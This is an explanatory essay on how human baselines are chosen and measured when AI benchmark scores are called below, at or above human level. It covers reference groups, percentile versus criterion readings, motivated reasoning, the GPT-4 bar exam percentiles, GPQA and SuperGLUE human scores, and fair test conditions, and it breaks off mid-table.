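# Human baselines for judging artificial intelligence, and how to discount wishful thinking

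## What a human baseline is and how wishful thinking enters

A human baseline is a measured or assumed level of human performance on a task, used as a reference point for a machine's score. Anyone who describes an artificial intelligence system as below, at or above human level needs one. The people whose performance defines the baseline are the reference group, which may be all adults, the professionals in one field or a handful of champions.

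The machine's score usually comes from a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which a community of researchers takes up as a shared way of comparing methods. The dataset specifies the task (labeling a few thousand photographs, say), and the metric reduces the system's successes and failures across the dataset to a single number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) widens this definition to include tests in which people interact with the system. Neither definition requires a human score, largely for historical reasons. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI evaluation grew out of machine learning, where researchers wanted to know which of two competing methods did better on a task. They could find that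 out without knowing how a person would do.

A score of 85% is not enough to judge whether a system performs at human level. Most adults might get 99% on a test of sums for ten-year-olds, which would make 85% a poor result, but do little better than guess on a test of graduate chemistry, where 85% would be remarkable.

Some efforts to improve benchmarks therefore address how human performance is reported. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark 15 points on this item if its makers state human performance and explain how they obtained the figure, 10 if they give the figure without the explanation, and 5 if they mention human performance only in passing. The explanation should say whether the people were average or expert. Even "expert" is vague, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, requires anyone who claims an expert baseline to name the participants'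 fields of expertise. It also requires them to describe what resources the participants had during the test.

### One test and three headlines

Take an invented test on which a machine scores 70%. The average adult scores 55%, the average professional in the field 75%, and the best professional 95%. A newspaper could print any of these headlines:

- Machine outperforms the average person
- Machine still falls short of professionals
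- Best human beats machine by 25 points

All of them are true. Someone who read only the first would probably disagree with someone who read only the last about whether the machine had reached human level. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which humans to compare the machine with, not about the scores.

Real reports conflict in a similar way. Romero and colleagues mention language models that surpassed people on certain academic benchmarks but did worse on more realistic tasks. Early tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, suggested near-human success, but later work found the apparent ability brittle. Romero and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the mix of tasks in each benchmark and to the people the researchers sampled.

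Psychologists also distinguish competence, what a person or system knows, from performance, what they do when prompted. All four scores in the invented example measure performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the examples of native English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed" although they know how to conjugate the verb, and babies who drop their favourite toys, perhaps because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity.

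### Standing among people and being able to do something

A test score can be read in two ways. A norm-referenced reading compares someone with other people, such as by saying that a runner came third in the village race. A criterion-referenced reading states what someone can do, such as run five kilometres without stopping. Only the first reading depends on who else ran, so third place means little if everyone else was slow. National Academies Press' *Glossary* says that a norm-referenced reading compares a score with those of "a specified reference population", which is another term for the reference group.

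*Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), an essay by the testing specialist James Popham, gives the example of a class that spends the year on 250 hard words and then takes a spelling test on a representative sample of them. A pupil who scores 90% has mastered about 90% of the 250 words. That score might put the pupil at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

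Read as a criterion-referenced score, the machine's 70% in the invented example means that it can answer about seven in ten questions of the kind on the test, provided the questions represent that kind fairly. This reading may be more useful to someone who wants to hand a job over to the machine, since a machine that makes that many mistakes can't do a job that tolerates only one in a hundred, however badly people do it. But "human level" is a norm-referenced claim, so supporting it requires human scores to compare with the machine's.

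The average adult score also doesn't show how the machine ranks among adults. Suppose adult scores follow a bell curve around 55% and have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. A machine that scores 70% then beats about 93% of adults. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it beats about 77%, although neither its score nor the adult average has changed. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting this kind of figure, the percentage of a large human sample that a system outperforms on the same tasks.

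The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term "criterion-referenced measurement" in 1963. During the Second World War he had tested trainees for bomber crews. Ranking them made sense because the military had limited openings and wanted the highest scorers. After the war he advocated carefully sequenced teaching materials that brought nearly all students close to full marks, which made ranking them almost meaningless. AI benchmarks have a related problem. When systems approach full marks, researchers modify the test or replace it with a harder one, and Romero and colleagues observe that the human baseline from the old test is then not very useful.

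In his essay for ASCD, Popham insists that the two terms describe interpretations of scores, not the tests themselves. For example, a school district can use a mathematics test to check whether pupils have mastered three skills and, after collecting results for a few years, use the same test to rank pupils. The glossary in the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) instead applies the term to the test itself, defining a "criterion-referenced test" as one that allows users to estimate how much of a specified body of content someone has learned. Popham's usage seems better for comparisons with machines, because people read the same benchmark score both ways, sometimes within one sentence.

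He also warns against confusing the criterion, which is the body of skill or knowledge under test, with a pass mark, which is a level somebody picked. With a pass mark of 65%, the invented machine passes and the average adult fails. At 72% both fail, though their ability at the task hasn't changed.

Criterion-referenced scales have their own weakness, which is that they don't share a unit. We can count how many two-digit numbers a person remembers and grade how well they monitor their own thinking, but there is no obvious way to say which result is higher. Romero and colleagues propose mapping such scales onto the human population, and they compare this to James Watt's use of horsepower to put very different sources of power on one scale. The human reference point is useful because people already have some idea of what people can do, though not necessarily an accurate one.

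### Wishes and honest mistakes

Wishful thinking is believing something, or believing it more firmly, because one wants it to be true. Motivated reasoning is searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. It is one way to arrive at a wishful belief, and it can feel exactly like careful thought.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. A directional goal influences which memories and rules come to mind. Students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their successes than their failures, and may build a theory about why their kind of personality suits academic work. They don't notice that what they know could also support the opposite conclusion.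 On Kunda's account, this bias is limited because people look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they can't construct one, they often have to accept the conclusion they dislike.

A human baseline can be wrong even when nobody wants a particular result. Some of the error is random. Suppose researchers test 25 professionals whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The sample average has a standard error of 3 points, so it will miss the true average by more than 5 points about one time in ten, just because of who happened to take part. Other errors are systematic, meaning that they push the result in one direction. Researchers with no opinion about machines will probably still set the baseline too high if they test graduate students for convenience and call the result the average adult's score. Testing specialists would also call this "bias", which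 the National Academies Press glossary defines as a systematic error in a test score.

An observer usually can't tell from a single mistaken verdict whether it came from wishful thinking or from prior beliefs. Psychologists argued about this problem for years. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the existing evidence for motivated reasoning in purely cognitive terms, arguing that people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. The same explanation can apply to judgments of AI. Someone who has lived through many inflated claims about AI may doubt the next one from experience alone, and someone who has watched scores climb for several years may expect another rise without hoping for it.

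Even researchers who sincerely want a fair comparison can produce a wrong baseline. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the information. Wanting to be accurate also failed to remove some errors, such as hindsight bias, and Kunda suggests that people probably had no better method at hand.

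### Where a wish can change the verdict

Some people want humans to come out ahead in this comparison, and others want the AI system to. A translator may want human translators to stay ahead because her income depends on it, and other people dislike the thought that a machine could do what they regard as distinctively human. The system's engineers and investors want it to succeed, and so perhaps does a patient who hopes it will help find a cure. Burnell and colleagues write that the capabilities of today's AI tools are "often underestimated or overhyped". This doesn't show how much of either error comes from wishes, but it is a reason to look for mistakes in both directions.

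Wishful thinking can distort the estimate of human ability, most easily when nobody has tested any people. A sceptic declares that any competent professional would get 90% on the invented test, and the machine's deficit grows from 5 points to 20. An enthusiast might instead recruit people who click through the questions without reading them, record an average of 40%, and announce that the machine is 30 points ahead of the public. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers question the performance of artificial systems closely but give very little critical thought to how they select and score the supposed human equivalent. People also misjudge human ability, including their own, when they aren't thinking about machines. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues for rigorous comparisons of people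 and algorithms on the same task, which would at least replace the guess with a measurement.

Estimates of machine ability leave as much room for wishful thinking. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task. If five runs of the invented machine gave 64%, 67%, 70%, 73% and 76%, an enthusiast could report 76%, which is above the average professional's score, and a sceptic could report 64%. An enthusiast also has little desire to check whether the system saw the answers during training. A sceptic may conclude from one absurd mistake that the correct answers were a fluke, although, as Firestone argues, a strange failure does not by itself prove that the underlying capacity is missing.

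Wishful thinking can also affect the choice of standard, even when all the numbers are accurate. The sceptic compares the machine with professionals because they do this work, while the enthusiast compares it with the average adult because most people who would use the machine are not professionals. Both reasons are respectable. If Kunda is right that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, that limit is weakest here, because there is a decent justification for every reference group. People can also change the standard after seeing the results. An enthusiast who had promised that the machine would match the best professional settles for the average adult, and a sceptic whose chosen standard the machine has passed decides that the test never had much to do with intelligence (a habit known as the AI effect).

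The larger the gap between two scores, the more distortion it takes to reverse the verdict. The invented machine trails the average professional by 5 points. Someone who lowers the professionals' average by 3 points and raises the machine's score by 3 puts the machine one point ahead, and neither change would look outrageous. To reverse the machine's 15-point lead over the average adult, a sceptic would have to shift both scores by more than 7 points. The best professional leads the machine by 25 points and would still be ahead if both scores were off by 12.

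## Which people to compare with

In March 2023 OpenAI launched the language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) put the result in the 90th percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so the researchers who ran the simulation used a chart from a recent sitting, which they mentioned in a footnote.

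Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the figure. A chart for a February sitting in Illinois does give roughly the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. On the Illinois charts, the middle February candidate scored about 264 out of 400 and the middle July candidate about 282. GPT-4's reported score was 298, and its percentile depends heavily on the group:

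| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

We can reconstruct the 45th percentile. Martínez estimated that 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of 100 first-timers, then, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69 have a lower score than GPT-4, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48th, which is what the same method gives for a score of 300.)

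The researchers who ran the simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez had also questioned GPT-4's score. He reproduced the multiple-choice result, but the essay graders had compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official scoring guide, and they reported no training in grading bar exams. If they were too generous, GPT-4's percentiles for the essays and the whole exam are too high in every comparison group.

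"Test takers" most naturally means July or first-time candidates, and GPT-4 beat the average one. But much of the public discussion was about lawyers. The people who passed are a better reference group for judging whether a machine could take over a trained person's work, and GPT-4 ranked slightly below the middle of that group. Even this comparison leaves out much of a lawyer's job. Martínez points out that the exam covers general law, not the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions.

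### Experts and skilled outsiders

The gap between specialists and other capable people can be much larger. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed so that a web search wouldn't give away the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports that experts with PhDs scored 65% on it, while skilled non-experts who could use the web scored 34%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, nine points below the non-experts.

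Artificial Analysis reports these scores for GPQA Diamond, the 198 most difficult questions, but they probably belong to a larger set of GPQA questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a table of machine scores, a question qualified for Diamond only if expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. Those experts can't have averaged 65% on questions chosen because they answered them correctly.

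This way of choosing questions also exaggerates the gap between experts and outsiders. Some validators will have been lucky and some non-experts unlucky, and a new group of each would probably score closer together. A fair baseline for Diamond therefore needs people who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group of PhD holders in 2024. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that its model o1 was the first to outscore them on Diamond, but adds that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in general. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress.

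On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in Vals AI's table, with 189 of the 198 questions correct (95.45%). Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because so many score near the top. The best models now beat both experts and skilled non-experts, so the choice of comparison group affects only the size of their lead. In 2024 that choice could determine whether the model or the humans were ahead. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, gets about 50% in the same table, well above the 34% of skilled non-experts and well below the experts.

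Expert baselines also don't show how narrow expertise is. A chemist with a PhD is not an expert in particle physics. OpenAI's experts averaged almost 70%, but if they answered only questions in their own fields, probably none of them would score that high on the whole test.

### Champions

Comparing a machine with champions shows whether anyone can still do better than it. This matters to people who want the machine to do something nobody has managed, such as prove an open conjecture, but the comparison is a poor guide to almost everything else. A chess program that narrowly loses to the world champion would beat nearly everyone else, and we wouldn't learn this from a report that it lost.

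Beating people at one task is also weak evidence of ability at others. Hernández-Orallo recalls in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but needed another 20 years, and completely different methods, to match people at Go.

Comparisons with elite performers can also conceal unequal effort. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 13.9 out of 15 on AIME, a mathematics exam for very strong American high-school students, which would place it among the top 500 in the country. To get that score, o1 produced 1,000 answers to each problem and a separate scoring function ranked them, whereas a student submits only one answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1.

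### Whoever is easy to recruit

Most researchers don't have easy access to champions. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to use people who are "easy to get", such as graduate students, their own collaborators or crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks. A crowd-worker baseline shows how well people do when hired this way, so it is the right comparison if the machine would take over the same work, such as labelling photographs. It is a weak basis for claims about people in general, because we often know little about who took part or how hard they tried.

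Psychologists have a similar problem, because many of their studies use people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. A large sample doesn't necessarily help. Romero and colleagues use results from ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests that nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries took in its original study. About three quarters of them were in the United States, most were students, and their average age was 26. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average would be about 0.05 points. The average would be a very precise estimate for this group, but it could still differ from the average for humanity by ten points.

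### Adults who finished school

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to choose the people deliberately. In their proposal, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, evaluators first test the system on a broad range of tasks it has not seen before. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties.

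Eight of the faculties are basic ones:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

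AI systems should be compared with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely to capture the range of human ability. They limit the sample to adults with this much schooling because they also want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, and people usually develop the knowledge those situations require through education and adult life.

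A representative sample of educated adults seems a sensible group for testing whether a system can do what an ordinary educated adult can do. But it leaves adults who left school early out of "human level", which probably raises the baseline. "Representative" also needs a specified population, since a sample that represents American adults would not represent Indonesian ones.

Percentiles are better than a single pass mark at the human average, which Hernández-Orallo calls a misleading threshold for human-level performance. But percentiles for ten faculties need careful reading when taken together. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that scores above the human median on every faculty. Such a system is more evenly able than most of the people it is compared with, so it does not resemble an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score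 above the median on all ten. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would.

In a more demanding profile, the system scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues considered a somewhat stronger requirement, that it match the best person in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum depends on one person and tends to rise as more people take part. Suppose scores on the invented test from earlier, where adults average 55%, have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 100 adults would score about 80% on average, and the best of 10,000 about 94%. The 99th percentile is about 78% however many people researchers test, and a larger sample only improves the estimate of it.

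Even the 99th percentile of adults can be a low bar for specialised knowledge. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, a system could know more law than 99% of adults but less than every lawyer. Some forecasters' definitions of general AI use a percentile of professionals instead. Burnell and colleagues say that no practical sample will capture the full scope of human ability, so a system with this profile would need further scrutiny. Their paper presents profiles only for hypothetical systems, and many of the tests the scheme requires don't exist yet, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

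### Everyone alive

Romero and colleagues aim to compare machines with a wider group, the whole world population, without testing anyone new. This baseline shows how rare an ability is among humans. It could also provide a fixed scale on which researchers can place any machine or any group of people, such as 15-year-olds or lawyers.

They begin with five existing tests for which they could find the percentage of people who got each question right. They use only questions that don't need a picture.

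| Test | Who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 | 300, from 30 countries |
| ICAR | Mostly young adults, many in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 |

A language model then rates each question, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more, for how much it requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. The ratings follow written descriptions of the levels and don't depend on how many people got the question right.

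Unusually, Romero and colleagues then ask language models to convert the test takers' success rate into a success rate for everyone alive. In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that relates his step length to his number of steps per minute. Only 19% got it right. The researchers give the model the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and ask how likely a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would be to answer correctly. They tell it to consider differences between countries, access to education, forgetting, age and health.

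Finally, they turn the estimated success rate, p, into a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale, and each step up means that B times fewer people succeed. If everyone can answer a question, p is 1 and the level is 0. If one person in 100 can answer it, the level is 2 when B = 10, because 10² = 100, and about 6.6 when B = 2, because 2^6.6 ≈ 100. The same question has a different level for the same people when the base changes, so we can't interpret a level without knowing the base.

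The written descriptions originally assumed a base of 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues checked this by comparing the rated levels with the estimated success rates. They found a base of about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, about 5 for knowledge and about 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Level 3 would then mean one person in roughly 33,000 for volume but one in two for spatial reasoning, so a machine at level 3 on both would be extraordinary only in volume. Some of these bases are unreliable. For social reasoning, there were so few hard questions that estimated difficulty fell as the rated level rose.

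#### How good are the estimates?

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the world figures can't be checked directly. Romero and colleagues instead test the method on a smaller problem where they already know the answer. They tell a language model how one subgroup did on a test, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and ask it to estimate the result for everyone who took that test.

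The five models' estimates were wrong by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. A cruder method is to skip the language model and assume that the whole group did exactly as well as the subgroup. That method is wrong by about 7 points on ICAR, so the models roughly halve the error. On TIMSS it is wrong by about 13 points; two of the five models did about a point better and the other three did worse. The crude method was also better than all five models at identifying which TIMSS questions were harder.

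The TIMSS results also differ by country. Romero and colleagues sorted the countries into two clusters. In one, made up mostly of Western and English-speaking countries, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the estimates were practically useless for predicting which questions people found hard. Romero and colleagues regard this as a strength because the method gets worse predictably with cultural distance rather than failing at random. That is hard to accept, because the second cluster also includes Finland, which is not as culturally remote from England as Egypt is. More importantly, a method for estimating how the whole world would do has to work outside the English-speaking countries, because most people live there.

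Extrapolating to the whole world is also a bigger step than the one they tested. For ICAR questions, one model's world estimates differed from the actual test takers' success rates by about 17 points on average, and another's by about 34. The two models' estimates must therefore differ from each other by at least about 17 points on average, and we can't tell which are closer to the truth.

A three-point error in the estimated percentage matters more for harder questions. With B = 10, estimating 53% when the truth is 50% moves a question by less than 0.03 of a level, while estimating 4% when the truth is 1% moves it by 0.6 of a level. The scale is therefore least reliable for rare abilities, which is where people most want to know whether machines have surpassed humans.

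#### A language model helps to set the standard

Romero and colleagues use a language model to help define the human standard by which people will judge language models. They argue that this only looks circular, because we could also take the average length of a human foot as a unit and then use it to measure individual feet and other objects.

This answers the worry that humans can't be both the unit and the thing measured, but not the worry about who estimated the human average. If a language model's estimates are too low for people in countries that its training data covers badly, the human standard drops and every machine looks better against it. If the estimates treat people everywhere as having had a good school education, the standard rises and machines look worse. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases and that the scales might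 treat particular cultural or educational norms as universal. Researchers could settle this by giving a few dozen of the questions to representative samples in several neglected countries and seeing how far the estimates miss. Until someone does, the world scale is better for rough comparisons than for close ones.

Even with perfect estimates, everyone alive may not be the right group to compare with, because it includes babies and people with severe cognitive decline. Romero and colleagues admit that including them may make "human level" easier for a machine to reach than a baseline of healthy, educated people would. A machine that does better than the average of everyone alive may therefore not be much use for office work.

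### Teams and institutions

In all of these groups, people take the test alone. A February 2026 article in The Conversation argues that individuals are the wrong unit of comparison. Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and on a language that people refined over thousands of years. Groups can outperform their most capable member when they communicate well and bring different perspectives. On this view, a machine that beats a person at an exam has not surpassed human intelligence, because human intelligence is collective.

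There is something to this. Suppose three professionals who would each get 75% on the invented test answer separately and go with the majority. On yes-or-no questions they would get about 84%, if their mistakes were independent. The machine that scored 70% was 5 points behind one professional and is 14 points behind three. Real colleagues tend to make some of the same mistakes, so voting would gain them less, but they can also talk to each other and divide up the work. (Panel scores, such as those for the ARC-AGI puzzles, combine people's results without letting them cooperate.)

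Pooling answers can help machines as well as people. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers from o1 on each AIME problem, its score rose from 74% to 83%. Burnell and colleagues also note that modern systems may be able to call on other AI systems, although the article says that AI systems work in isolation. If AI is compared with a team of people, the AI side should probably be a team too.

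The line between individual and collective intelligence is also less sharp than the article suggests. A chemist who answers a GPQA question relies on two centuries of other chemists' work, so an individual's score already includes some of what the collective achieved. The same is true of a language model's score, because the model learned from what people wrote.

The main reply to the article is that many practical decisions are about individuals. A clinic considering an AI system to read X-rays wants to know how the system compares with the radiologist who reads them now, and the achievements of medicine as a whole don't help the clinic choose. Teams or institutions are the right baseline for larger claims, such as the claim that AI could do the work of a research laboratory. That baseline would be much harder to measure, because laboratories differ in money, equipment and time as well as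 ability, and a single result wouldn't show which of these made the difference.

Treating automation as a swap of one person for one machine is also a simplification. Hernández-Orallo argues that automation has mostly moved workers into different tasks instead of replacing them. People set goals for the systems, monitor them and adapt their decisions, and even when a task looks fully automated, someone is usually doing new work to keep it going. If the radiologist will stay and check the system's readings, the clinic should compare the radiologist working alone with the radiologist and the system working together, because it can't predict their joint performance from their separate scores.

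## Giving people and machines the same task under the same conditions

On the invented test from earlier, the average professional scored 75% and the machine 70%. Suppose the professionals had an hour, a calculator and some practice questions, while the machine had to answer immediately, with no calculator or practice. The five-point gap might then come entirely from the test conditions. If instead only the machine had a calculator, the professionals' real lead may be larger than five points.

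Firestone argues for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither side fails because of a constraint that has little to do with the ability under test. He borrows the idea from psychologists who study infants and animals. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't start speaking English, but that may be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. So researchers placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he didn't need to speak, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

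### Three ways to make a comparison fairer

Firestone illustrates each of his three factors with a case from image classification, in which an artificial neural network names what a picture shows.

Researchers can give the machine human limitations. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks at a screen through an eye that blurs fine detail. This difference weakens one argument that networks process images very differently from us. A change too small for people to notice can make a network label an orange as a power drill, and some researchers took this as proof. One team therefore fitted networks with a model of the human retina and altered pictures to fool them. To make those networks mistake a cat for a dog, the team had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture only briefly called it a dog too.

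Researchers can also impose the machine's limitations on people. Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the same pattern as grey bars above a swirl, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from labels on that list, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

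Sometimes each side needs its own version of the task. One study tested people to select small patches of photographs from which they could recognise an object, such as an aeroplane. When the patches shrank slightly, people's accuracy collapsed, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But when another team selected patches by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply.

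Tailoring the task like this lets someone who wants the machine to succeed explain away any failure by proposing one more unfair constraint. Firestone responds that some gaps remain even after such tailoring. Nine networks of a type common in image recognition did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Poor eyesight can't explain why people did better, and both sides had the same two possible answers. This is good evidence of a real difference between people and those networks, but not between people and all machines.

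### A grammar test with and without practice

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", even though "cabinets" is closer. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could handle such sentences by checking whether each gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The models made almost no mistakes with "holds" when it came directly after "man". When three words separated the two and the nouns on either side of "man" were plural, the models chose the wrong form more than half the time.

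*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported that people did better than chance on this kind of sentence. In that experiment, 61 Italian students looked for mistakes in Italian sentences. They read instructions, completed 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, and were told after every sentence whether they had answered correctly. GPT-2 received no instructions, practice or feedback.

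The researcher Andrew Lampinen gave language models a few example sentences to make up for this. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) adds that Lampinen used two versions of the model Chinchilla. With two examples, the smaller version at least matched people and the larger one beat them on almost every type of sentence. Those two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received.

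Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain all of the difference. They explain some of it, because both versions improved again when Lampinen gave them eight examples instead of two. A model is unlikely to learn the grammar of nested sentences from two examples, so they probably showed the model what the task was.

This correction helped only the machines, and another difference had already favoured them. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't look back, whereas a language model has access to the whole sentence so far. People would probably make fewer mistakes with the sentence on paper. The researchers should have let the students reread if they wanted to test whether people know the rule, but not if they wanted to test how well people follow speech, since listeners can't go back over what they've heard.

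Practice doesn't always close the gap either. In the n-back task from psychology, a person sees a series of letters and says whether the current one matches the letter two or three places earlier. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), models got short practice sequences with feedback, much as a human participant would. One small model, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, didn't give two correct answers in a row within ten attempts. Another improved on the two-back version but got worse on the three-back version. As with Nim, failure after suitable practice is better evidence of a missing ability than failure without practice.

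### Instructions, tools, time, fatigue and attempts

The wording of the instructions is the easiest condition to equalise. *CogGym* (2026), a system for running psychology experiments on people and models, gives models the same instructions, material and answer options as the human participants. Identical instructions don't necessarily help the machine. In a study that Lappin describes, five models and a group of people followed the same instructions to write stories about the same sequences of film images. People scored 0.50 on a measure of coherence, and the best models scored 0.45. When both groups received longer instructions, people scored 0.48 and the best model scored 0.46.

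Identical wording can make different demands on people and models. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study that asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did worse on this question than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, easy for people but not for some models.

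Tools raise similar problems. Language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which the models did badly without a programming tool, while people could keep looking back at the shuffled alphabet. Testing the models with the tool would show which explanation was right. The software that provides a model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and every score depends on both the model and its harness.

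Giving people and machines equal time means little, because machines work at different speeds from people and from each other. For many models, the nearest equivalent to a time limit is a limit on how much text they may produce or how much money they may spend while working on a problem. Mercor (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 13% on an accounting benchmark with a spending limit of $1 and 56% with a limit of $50. Someone could accurately quote the first figure to argue that the model is bad at accounting.

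People also get tired and bored. The Italian students judged 540 sentences in two 45-minute sessions, and they made some mistakes even on easy ones, which the researchers put down to occasional lapses of attention. Mistakes on easy sentences indicate how much of the error has nothing to do with difficulty. If people miss 5% of the mistakes in very easy sentences and 25% in hard ones, lapses probably account for about 5 of those 25 points. Someone studying grammatical knowledge should subtract those points, but a publisher choosing between a proofreader and a machine should keep them, because a proofreader's attention will lapse at work as well.

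The number of attempts can matter more than any of these conditions. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 professional tasks, the best model completed 24% on its first attempt. If it had a 24% chance of completing each task on every attempt, it would complete about 89% of them at least once in eight attempts. The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to keep failing the same hard tasks. Somebody would also have to recognise a successful attempt among the eight. A comparison should give people and machines the same number of attempts, or count the work of choosing a successful one.

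### How machines beat people at SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE is a set of ten tests of natural language understanding (NLU) in English, from 2019. SQuAD is an older test in which a person or machine answers questions about Wikipedia articles. By early 2023 the best systems had overtaken the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tests and on both versions of SQuAD. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how the human scores were obtained. The table gives its findings for six of the SuperGLUE tests.

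| Test | The task | Share of items people saw | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 3% | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| COPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 20% | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| RTE | Decide whether one statement follows from another | 17% | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning twice | 21% | unknown | 80.0 | 77.7 |
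| ReCoRD | Fill a gap using a news passage | 100% | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC | Judge possible answers about a paragraph | 100% | unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |

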